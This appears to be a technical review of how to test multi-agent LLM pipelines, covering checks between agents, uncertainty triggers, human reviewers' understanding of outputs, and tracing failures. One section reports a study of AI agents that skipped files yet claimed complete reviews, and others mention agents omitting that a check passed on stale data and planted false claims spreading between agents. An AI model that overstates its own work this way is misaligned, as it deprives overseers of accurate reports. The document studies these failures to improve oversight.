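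According to the model, a claim that few agents hold starts to spread if βρ(A) > δ. The matrix A records which agents read which, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly messages can circulate. For five agents, ρ(A) is 4 if every agent reads every other, 2 if all messages go through a hub, and 0 in a one-way chain.

The test therefore never gives a warning for a one-way chain, because nothing circulates there, yet a false claim can still reach every agent in the chain. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in six agent frameworks. Two were set up as chains, and on average 89% of agents adopted the notice in one and 100% in the other. In the other four frameworks, it reached every agent. Some of these teams included a reviewer.

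In the hub arrangements, a claim planted with the hub reached every agent, while one planted with an ordinary worker reached 16% of agents in one framework and 10% in the other. If a team can run only a few checks, the hub's messages are a good place to start.

Xie and colleagues also report more "polluted rounds" when corrections came later, rising from 1.0 for a correction at step 2 to 3.9 for one at step 6. But this measure counts the bad material produced before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if late corrections were just as easy to make.

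### Blocking false claims between agents

The remedy in *From Spark to Fire* is software that sits between the agents and checks each message:

1. It splits the message into separate claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims already confirmed.
3. It lets through claims that the record supports, and blocks a message if any of its claims contradict the record. The sender gets the evidence and has to rewrite the message.
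4. For a claim that the record neither supports nor contradicts, it follows one of three policies. "Speed" passes the claim on with a warning, "Strict" verifies every such claim, and "Balanced" verifies only those from influential agents, such as hubs and summarisers.

Xie and colleagues tested this against planted false claims, many of them presented as company policy or urgent security advice. The table gives averages for three frameworks and includes agents that reviewed their own messages for comparison. A usable result is a finished output without the false claim.

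| Method | Runs that kept the false claim out | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 12,749 |
| Speed | 89% | 21,227 |
| Balanced | 93% | 30,844 |
| Strict | 94% | 57,610 |

Balanced did almost as well as Strict with about half the tokens, which supports concentrating checks on influential agents. Some results were weaker than the averages. In one framework, Speed kept out only 58% of the claims presented as policy.

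The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the step that blocks a message and returns it, only 3.1% of runs kept the false claim out, compared with 2.2% with no defence. That version still detected claims between agents and used about 35,000 tokens per run. An early check is no more effective than a late one if it can't stop or correct anything. This comparison is better evidence about repair than the financial experiment, because the checks ran at the same points and only the system's ability to act on them changed.

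Like the financial gates, this system needs a reliable source to check claims against. It used a knowledge base the researchers built themselves, and GPT-4o-mini, an old model, helped verify claims.

### Pausing when an agent's answers disagree

Another approach is to intervene only when an agent seems unsure, as the HASSUM system does in *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026). When a worker agent answers, HASSUM generates four more answers to the same prompt and calculates semantic entropy (the spread of meanings, as before) and semantic density, which is high when the answers' embeddings are close together.

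The orchestrator accepts the answer if density is at least 0.8 and entropy is at most 1.1. Otherwise it can rephrase the question, try another worker or ask several at once. The entropy limit is lenient. Five answers with three different meanings, split two, two and one, have an entropy of 1.05 (with natural logarithms, which match the paper's figures) and pass that test.

HASSUM raised accuracy from 70% to 78% on yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, from 19% to 41% on questions that invite common misconceptions, and from 25% to 61% on a test of refusing harmful requests. But accuracy fell from 68% to 54% and from 55% to 45% on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several sources, as many research pipelines do. On those two sets, the extra rounds corrected few errors and changed many right answers to wrong ones. Changes on four other benchmarks ranged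 from a 3-point loss to an 8-point gain.

Using only one score was worse than using none. Cognizant's *Building More Reliable Multi-Agent Systems with Semantic Uncertainty* (2026), a summary of the work, reports 66% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions with density alone and 64% with entropy alone. In one example, a worker wrongly named Andrew Mellon as the founder of the University of Pittsburgh. With entropy alone, the system accepted this because the sampled answers agreed. With density alone, it asked again, got another answer that relied on the wrong founder, and accepted it because density had risen from 0.65 to 0.80. With both scores, it kept asking until it reached the right answer.

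Most configurations ran only once. The version without the scores also didn't get the same extra computation, so some of the gains may come from more attempts. The trigger also misses consistent errors. When Knowlton and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for the workers, the sampled answers nearly always agreed, so there were fewer interventions, but 22% of the final answers were still wrong. In the drug-trial pipeline, the extraction agent could fill in the form five times and omit the age limit every time, because the form has no field for it.

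### Fixed gates or triggered checks?

Running expensive checks selectively can save a lot. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) used a small model to score each action that a coding agent proposed. If the score was low, the system generated alternatives and chose the best. The table compares this with generating alternatives at every step, showing the share of bug reports solved and the cost relative to no checks.

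| When the system compared alternatives | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75.5% (1.00×) | 72.6% (1.00×) |
| At every step, judged by the agent's own model | 75.3% (3.35×) | 72.7% (3.99×) |
| At every step, judged by a small untrained model | 76.4% (2.26×) | 72.5% (2.03×) |
| After a low score from the same untrained model | 76.9% (1.20×) | 73.6% (1.17×) |
| After a low score from a trained version | 77.2% (1.09×) | 74.3% (1.13×) |

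The trained version compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. The accuracy gains are small, and results vary by about a point between runs, but the savings are large. The cost figures don't include running the small model, and the checks choose an agent's next action instead of examining a handoff.

Whether a trigger misses more errors than other ways of choosing cases depends on whether the agents are wrong together. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated this for nine agents voting yes or no. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they share bad evidence and most of them are wrong. A verifier with a 2% error rate can replace the vote in about a quarter of cases. These are the percentages of wrong verdicts:

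| Agents' error rate on bad evidence | No checks | Check close votes | Check at random | Check where the expected gain is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.6 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 11.8 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 6.7 |

In the first row, disagreement is a good trigger for verification. In the second, it does worse than choosing cases at random, because bad evidence now makes the agents agree. The best policy there is to verify the unanimous votes first, 24% of which are wrong. The verifier's modeled error rate stays at 2% on bad evidence, which assumes that the verifier doesn't rely on that evidence. Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend checking a sample of real cases at every level of agreement before deciding which ones to verify.

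A trigger can also determine which type of check runs. In simulations, Anand and Singh compared a fixed mix of checks with a policy that switched to a more robust check when a signal suggested the cheap one had become unreliable. For the same spending, switching reduced the share of wrong outputs from 18.3% to 13.7%. Switching made no difference when the signal was uninformative or when the same check was best either way.

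These results favour combining exact checks in code with slower checks by a model or a person. The exact checks use little compute, so they can run at every handoff where there is a source to compare with. The slower checks can focus on influential agents, doubtful results, and a random sample of the results that nothing flagged. Without that sample, the team can't estimate how many confident errors are getting through.

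A fixed gate that raises no alarm needs investigating too. *Maat* lists five possible reasons: the artifact may be correct, the test may never have created the error, an earlier gate may have stopped the run, the agent may have fixed the error itself, or the gate may be reading the wrong field. Only in the first case did the gate check the artifact and correctly let it pass.

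## Do human reviewers understand what the pipeline gives them?

The last handoff in many pipelines goes to a person, who reads the final output and approves it, rejects it or acts on it. Reviewers may approve an output because they checked it, found it plausible or were in a hurry, and the log looks the same in each case. Yet teams often treat approval as a sign that the output was good.

Suppose a hospital manager approves the sentence "the drug cuts relapse by a third". The manager almost certainly understands the claim, but the sentence doesn't include its basis or uncertainty. Even a manager who knew both could miss an error, such as a misread digit, without opening the original report. Approval alone doesn't show whether a reviewer understands the claim, knows its basis, knows its uncertainty, or can spot an error in it, so a tester has to measure each of these separately.

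### Confident reviewers who miss the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, which broke a stated requirement but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

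Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the session, average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30) than when they had not (4.12).

Most of them had tried to check the code:

| What the participant did | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
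|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the supplied ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two defects without a targeted test. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's balance but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. The biggest drop in the table comes from participants whose checks were never that specific.

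Time spent on a task was more closely related to catching the defect than confidence was. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the extra time presumably went on fixing it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. The rate also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the 39% average is a poor guide to other kinds of defect.

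### A clearer display can make wrong answers more convincing

One remedy is to show reviewers what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and displays a log of its steps with screenshots.

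In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. Participants found the log long and repetitive.

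The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each format had different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows whether the plan made sense, but the agent may still have carried out a step badly.

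For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist and linked each item to the log and to highlighted screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could use the web to check them.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
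| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The other results are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the time saving includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

The extra confidence may come from how the researchers made the checklist. They wrote it by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. The reviewer then saw the agent's mistake presented as if it had been checked, much as a clean artifact can hide one agent's doubt from the next.

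### The shortcuts developers take

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents regularly. Much of their oversight took place before the agent started. They limited what it could do, drafted plans with it and broke the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. When they reviewed the result, they relied on four shortcuts:

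- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

Reviewers who relied on the first two shortcuts would miss the errors in the experiments above, where wrong answers came from reasonable-looking processes and silent defects passed the checks. The fourth means that people trust the agent most where they are least able to judge it. One developer released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the result more if they agreed, although both agents can miss the same problem.

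One developer, however, approved every line individually because colleagues needed someone who knew exactly how the code worked. Twelve of the 17 developers were from the researchers' own company, and most gave their agents small tasks. The interviews show that people take shortcuts because reading everything takes too long, but they can't show how often a shortcut lets an error through.

### When the final report overstates the work

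A reviewer who sees only the final report depends on the agent's account of its own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable that account is. The researchers gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. Each task's files fitted in every model's context window.

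Software then used the log to identify the files each agent had read. The standard was lenient, since one line found nowhere else was enough for a file to count as "touched". A separate model judged what the agent's report said about coverage. These are the results for 1,140 runs:

| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) |
| Missed at least one file and said the review was incomplete | 152 (13.3%) |
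| Missed at least one file and didn't disclose it | 213 (18.7%) |
| Missed at least one file and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) |

Agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs produced a misleading report. The rate of misleading reports in those runs ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The reader of a report doesn't know whether the agent opened every file. If none of the agents that did so reported a gap, then 988 reports gave no warning, and only 366 of those (37%) came from agents that had opened every file. In this benchmark, then, a report without a warning was more likely than not to come from an agent that had left a file unread.

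The gaps led agents to miss defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers had a warning. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 2% of the time when they had not. A reviewer therefore can't interpret "no problems found" without knowing what the agent read.

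In a separate experiment with six models, requiring delegation to sub-agents increased the share of runs that touched every file. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the report didn't include this in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. This may be because the lead agent sees only its sub-agents' summaries, which may not show what they skipped, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

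These rates don't apply to agent work in general, because Smyth and colleagues designed the five tasks to require thorough reading and developed them mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. They used ordinary code to determine which files the agents had touched, so a pipeline could do the same and attach a list of unopened files to every report instead of relying on the agent to disclose them. The list would still miss shallow reading. In 17.8% of the runs where agents touched every file, they read less than half of the lines.

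### Pointing reviewers to the decisions that matter

A list of files doesn't tell the reviewer which of the agent's decisions need checking. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, propose a method for finding those decisions, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph:

1. Ordinary code divides the log or the program files into pieces of evidence and records where each came from.
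2. It groups the pieces into behaviours. In a log, a behaviour consists of a demand, the action that followed and the response.
3. It groups related behaviours and links the groups.
4. A monitoring model reads the result, lists the decisions a user should verify and cites the evidence for each.

The researchers tested eight models as monitors. One set of 100 cases came from real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Each monitor received only the record from before the objection. With the raw log, the models cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. With the graph, all eight models improved, and the range rose to 37% to 61%.

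Another set contained programs whose behaviour had changed in ways the existing tests didn't detect, much like the silent defects. The graph raised the models' scores for locating the changes by 0.05 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, but scores for explaining the changes rose by less than 0.05. As with the programmers, finding the evidence was a separate problem from understanding it.

The researchers also added the method to the coding agent Codex for five research tasks. In one, checks of a connection to an outside service passed only because the software reused a stored response. With the graph, Codex told the user that it hadn't verified the live connection. Without the graph, it didn't disclose the main problem in any of the five tasks. These cases are illustrations, and the researchers didn't measure whether people who receive such reports understand more or make better decisions.

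### How people read hedges and confidence scores

A doubt that survives every handoff between agents helps only if the reader can use it to tell good results from bad ones. The clearest test of this is in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). The researchers showed 210 participants recordings of a puzzle in which a person who couldn't see the board described a piece, and GPT-4.1 chose one and placed it. Participants said whether they would accept each move. Only 36% of the moves were correct.

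Each participant was in one of five groups:

| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% |
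| The original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original message alone, participants accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. The description helped because participants could compare it with the instruction. Hedges helped further when the researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, added hedges only to those moves.

In a real pipeline, the wrong results aren't identified in advance, so the fourth row is the realistic one. Compared with the description alone, hedges based on the model's own uncertainty reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 6.9 percentage points and of correct moves by 18.5 points. Participants noticed the hedges and became more cautious, but on these moves the model's uncertainty predicted its mistakes no better than chance. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and this comparison was exploratory. In the researchers' separate tests, though, the uncertainty of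 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also predicted their errors only weakly.

Showing people which parts of an answer are uncertain doesn't necessarily help either. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or shading on doubtful words. The shading made people agree with the AI more often. The step scores made them check other sources, such as the web, less. No display reliably improved accuracy. The researchers calculated the scores differently for each display and didn't select them for quality, so better scores might have produced better results.

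Verbal hedges change what readers believe, but not uniformly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that the uncertainty wording in a model's explanation changed people's confidence in its answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier work and notes that people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models also assign higher probabilities to such phrases than people typically do. A reader may therefore take a model's "likely" to mean a lower probability than the model would.

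General warnings are even less useful because they don't identify which claim to check. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information, warnings about AI's risks reduced people's trust in language models but didn't significantly affect their confidence in their decisions.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on answers whether or not they were correct. Sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones.

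### Does agent design weaken oversight?

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way developers build agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Agents produce plans, actions and text faster than anyone can follow, and they ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests. People who no longer do the work themselves lose the skills they need to judge it. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny. The paper presents this last step as a risk and does not test it experimentally.

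Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary but not sufficient, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no interface can make up for exhaustion or a lack of expertise. They also recommend having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, giving them breaks, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval.

The experiments partly support both sides. The new Magentic-UI interface made people more confident in wrong answers. But in the puzzle study, showing people the board cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 30%. The board showed which piece the model had placed, whereas the Magentic-UI checklist repeated the agent's own account. This suggests that an interface helps most when it gives reviewers evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account.

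None of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether skills decline. In the programming study, participants improved, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and their confidence was no better calibrated than before.

### A comprehension test

A test of the reader should begin with the normal task, in which the reviewer reads the final page and decides whether to approve it. The tester then asks about the four things that a reader needs to know before acting on a claim. For the drug-trial page, the questions and full answers could be:

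| Question | Full answer |
|---|---|
| Source: what is the figure based on? | An interim report on 30 treated and 30 untreated patients |
| Scope: which patients does it cover? | The trial excluded patients over 75 |
| Certainty: how sure is the result? | The data are also compatible with no benefit, or with some harm |
| Unresolved conditions: what is still outstanding? | The trial hasn't finished |

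Reviewers should answer in their own words, because multiple-choice options could reveal that an age limit exists. They should also be free to answer "the page doesn't say". If the page omits the age limit, that is the best answer, and a reviewer who answers "all patients" is guessing. The tester should count these two answers separately.

Testing three groups of reviewers can show where understanding is lost. The first group gets the pipeline's page, the second gets a page that a person wrote to include all four answers, and the third gets the pipeline's page with the original report. Suppose they answer 40%, 70% and 85% of the questions correctly. The 30-point gap between the first two groups comes from what the pipeline left out or expressed badly. The second group's errors show that people miss things even on a complete page. Comparing the third group with the first shows how much access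 to the original report helps and how much review time it adds.

Some pages should contain seeded errors and, as in the test of uncertainty flags, others should contain none. A careful reader could catch some of the errors from the page alone, such as relapse rates of 30% and 20% described as a reduction of a half. Others, such as a misread digit, can be found only by checking the original report. If a reviewer without the report misses the digit, the pipeline is at fault for not providing a way to check it.

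Seeded errors should be rare and appear in random order, because an obvious failure can make people more alert. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in live work as well, and tracking whether reviewers approve faster or disagree less over time. A team doing this must remove each planted error before anyone acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

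The tester should record whether each answer is correct, how confident the reviewer was and how long the reviewer took. The share of wrong answers given with high confidence deserves particular attention, since those reviewers have no reason to look further. Timing can reveal approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the page, but a slow review doesn't prove that the reviewer understood it.

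The test also needs many judgements if the expected improvement is small. By the usual calculation, detecting a rise in accuracy from 73% to 77% with 80% probability takes about 1,700 judgements for each version of the page, and the Magentic-UI study had 48. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes about 90 for each version. Both figures assume independent judgements, so a test that collects several from each reviewer will need more.

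## How is an orchestration test built, run and scored?

A complete test separately scores the artifacts that agents pass on, the final output, and the reviewer's understanding of that output. The drug-trial pipeline is small enough to show every step.

### Deciding what must survive

The tester first reads the original report and lists what its eventual reader needs. Here the list contains the relapse figures, the interval, the interim status, the exclusion of patients over 75, and where each appears in the report. The tester should finish the list before looking at any agent's output, because a tester who has seen the output can easily accept whatever the agents kept.

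Next, the tester writes down what each artifact should contain. The wording can change along the way as long as the content stays.

| Item | Form | Analysis | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 6 of 30 and 9 of 30 | 20% and 30%, a reduction of one third | The same figures in plain words |
| Interval | 12 points worse to 32 points better | The same interval | The drug may make no difference, or do harm |
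| Interim status | Interim | Interim | The trial hasn't finished |
| Exclusion | Nobody over 75 | Nobody over 75 | No direct evidence about people over 75 |
| Source location | Page number for each value | The same page numbers | A link to those pages |

The form has no field for the exclusion, and writing this table shows, before any agent runs, that it has none for the source location either. Even a perfect extraction agent would therefore lose both.

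In the original run, the form kept three of the five items, the analysis kept two and the page kept one. It is fairer to score each agent on what it received, because three of the four items missing from the page never reached the writing agent. Scored this way, the extraction agent passed on three of five items, the analysis agent two of three, and the writing agent one of two.

### Planting losses

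Ordinary runs show how often the pipeline loses information, but they may not show how later agents respond to a rare loss. Testers can instead use fault injection, which means creating a fault on purpose at a chosen point and watching what follows. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

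These cases would suit the trial pipeline:

| Case | What the tester changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | All five items reach the page |
| Missing exclusion | Deletes the age limit from a complete form | The analysis agent looks it up or marks eligibility as unknown |
| False status | Changes "interim" to "final" on the form | An agent with access to the report corrects it |
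| Wrong count | Changes 6 relapses to 8 on the form | An agent with access to the report corrects it |
| Missing interval | Deletes the interval from the analysis | The writing agent asks for it and doesn't present the result as settled |
| Different trial | Supplies a final report with no age limit | The page has neither caveat |

The last case catches an agent that adds the same caveats to every page. If no later agent can open the report, nobody can correct the false status or the wrong count, so a failure in that setup is a fault in the pipeline's design.

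Most of these faults are silent, and agents were more likely to miss silent faults in the tool tests mentioned earlier. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar gap after altering the responses that five agent set-ups got from their tools. The agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 tests out of 10 for each type of fault in running the tool, but 4.2 to 5.2 for each type of fault in data quality. A team that tests only failed tool calls would therefore overestimate how well its pipeline handles a missing age limit.

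Testers have to keep the list of planted faults where neither the agents nor the scorer can read it. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks each fault in the trace, which helps a developer who reads the trace later. The software in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) writes each fault to a separate answer key, so a detector can't find the answer in the trace.

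The wording of a planted error can also make it easier to detect. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier to find the faulty turn in a run by looking at the words of each turn separately. It found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, which read the run up to that point, found 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Part of the classifier's gap comes from subject matter, since every coding failure in that test set was planted and most failures in tool-using tasks were natural. Still, a test made only of planted errors would rank the classifier above GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 found far more of the natural ones.

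The safest seeds are artifacts that the pipeline itself damaged. If the extraction agent omits the interval in 3 of 50 ordinary runs, the tester can reuse those three forms, which look exactly like what the analysis agent will receive in practice.

### Scoring the artifacts, the page and the reader

During each run, the software saves exactly what every agent received and produced, along with the versions of the model, prompt and tools. The tester then marks each item as kept, altered or lost in each artifact, compares the page with the expected page, and asks a reviewer the comprehension questions.

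Suppose the pipeline runs 40 times and each page goes to a different reviewer. The age limit appears on 20 forms and 28 pages, and 15 reviewers know about it. Later agents must have restored the limit in at least eight runs, so scoring only the forms would understate the pipeline's performance. At least 13 reviewers missed the limit on a page that included it, so scoring only the pages would overstate it. Averaging the three scores would hide both the restored limits and the missed ones.

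### What each kind of check can miss

A contract test checks that an artifact has the agreed fields, types and allowed values, and that the software handles them as agreed. *DSA* (Zhu and Shi, 2026) describes a suite for a system that uses agents to research stocks. The suite's 1,457 tests ran in 103 seconds without live data or models, and all of them passed.

Some of these tests cover a kind of loss that happens at handoffs, where missing data about a stock turns into a neutral signal. To prevent this, the system labels each block of evidence with a state such as "missing", "stale" or "fallback". Other tests cover a rule that the final risk check may turn "buy" into "hold" but may never make a decision bolder. Ordinary code can test both without judging any prose.

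Zhu and Shi point out that a valid schema doesn't make a conclusion correct, and they haven't tested the quality of the system's research. For example, the trial form's status field accepts "interim" or "final", so a false "final" passes. A confidence field that accepts any number from 0 to 1 would accept 0.97 even if the model had nearly chosen a different digit.

Mocked models, which return scripted replies, make runs repeatable. In one case from *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, scripted replies steered a conversation between a driver and a car-support agent to the point where the driver asked for winter tyres. The real model then took over, and software checked the trace to see whether it called the booking tool with the right reason, regardless of how it worded its reply. In the trial pipeline, a scripted extraction agent could return the same incomplete form every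 time, so any variation in the results would come from the analysis agent. But this wouldn't measure how often the real extraction agent produces such a form. The paper relies on the developers' own experience as evidence that this approach helps, and doesn't include a measured comparison.

Contract tests and mocks can't check whether a sentence has kept its meaning. A rule that searches the page for "interim" would pass "these are no longer interim results" and fail "the trial hasn't finished". Rules work well for numbers, names and identifiers, but for everything else the tester needs an entailment check of the kind described earlier, a model judge or a person, all of which make mistakes.

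The structural-testing paper recommends running the cheap tests first and stopping when one fails. If the form still has no field for the age limit, there is no need to pay a judge to read 40 pages.

### Tracing a failure to one agent and step

When the page lacks something, the tester goes through the saved artifacts in order and finds the first one without it. The age limit is first missing from the form, and the interim status is first missing from the analysis. The tester then checks what the agent that wrote that artifact had received, as the *AppSci-Bench* auditors did. If the software never gave the extraction agent the source page with the age limit, the agent isn't at fault.

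This works because the tester knows what to look for. When a run fails unexpectedly, somebody has to work out from the log which step went wrong, a task known as failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test whether language models could do this. It defined the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Labelling this step in the logs of 184 failures took three experts about 84 hours, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The models' best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. The models tested, such as OpenAI's o1, are now several generations old.

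Scores in 2026 were higher but still low. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to find where a plausible but false answer began. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 41.1%, against 8.7% for random guessing. When the mistake was in how the agent used its tools, Gemini found 14.6% and the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%. Longer runs were also harder, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more. *AgentHallu* left out runs on which four models had already agreed, so these scores may understate how well models do on ordinary failures.

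A team can more easily trace a failure to the step that caused it if it saves the agents' inputs as well as their outputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagnosing agent on 220 failures. It named the right step in about 17% of cases when it saw only the agents' outputs, and in 30.3% when it also saw their inputs and how the system was set up. Letting it rerun the system raised this to 33.3%.

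A method can also score high without finding what caused a failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 67% to 96% of the time on their customer-service runs. In most of these failures, the agent had stopped too early. No step had made success impossible, so by convention the label went to the stopping point. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and for those the last-step rule did little better than chance. A lost caveat often has no decisive step either, because a later agent can recover it as long as that agent can still open the report.

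### When several causes are valid

One objection to all these scores is that a failure may not have a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently label every step of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, only 16.2% were blamed by all three, and 56.1% were blamed by just one. Experts could differ because one expected the agents to search the web first while another thought it was fine to start with code.

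According to In and colleagues, models looked bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. That explains some of the low scores, but probably not all. The annotators for *AgentHallu* agreed on the responsible step 77.9% of the time before discussion, well above the best model's score. However, they had worked-out solutions and model-written suggestions to help.

Which agent is blamed also depends on the rule used. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the extraction agent is responsible for the missing age limit if fixing the form would have fixed the page. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent that was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't, so in the same run the analysis agent would be responsible if its job included comparing the form with the report.

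For someone who wants to fix the pipeline, it is more useful to ask which repairs change the result, since several can.

### Replacing one artifact and running again

To find out, the tester restores the run to the moment of the handoff, replaces one artifact, leaves everything else alone and lets the later agents continue. These are invented results for the age limit:

| Change | Pages with the age limit |
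|---|---|
| None, rerun from the saved form | 0 of 20 |
| Add the age limit to the form | 2 of 20 |
| Tell the analysis agent to copy every condition | 0 of 20 |
| Make both of these changes | 17 of 20 |
| Give the writing agent the original report | 15 of 20 |

The extraction agent did lose the age limit, as the saved artifacts indicated. But repairing the form alone would hardly help, because the analysis agent usually drops a condition that its arithmetic doesn't use. The team has two workable repairs, one of which needs two changes. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) uses replay to search for sets of repairs like these that include no unnecessary changes.

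A judge who reads the log can see that the form lacked the age limit and that the page was wrong, but can't tell whether the page would have been wrong anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example of how counting features in logs can mislead. In one set of attacks on agents, 84.6% of the test cases used responses from outside services, so the fact that 84.9% of the successful attacks came by that route does not show that it is a weak point.

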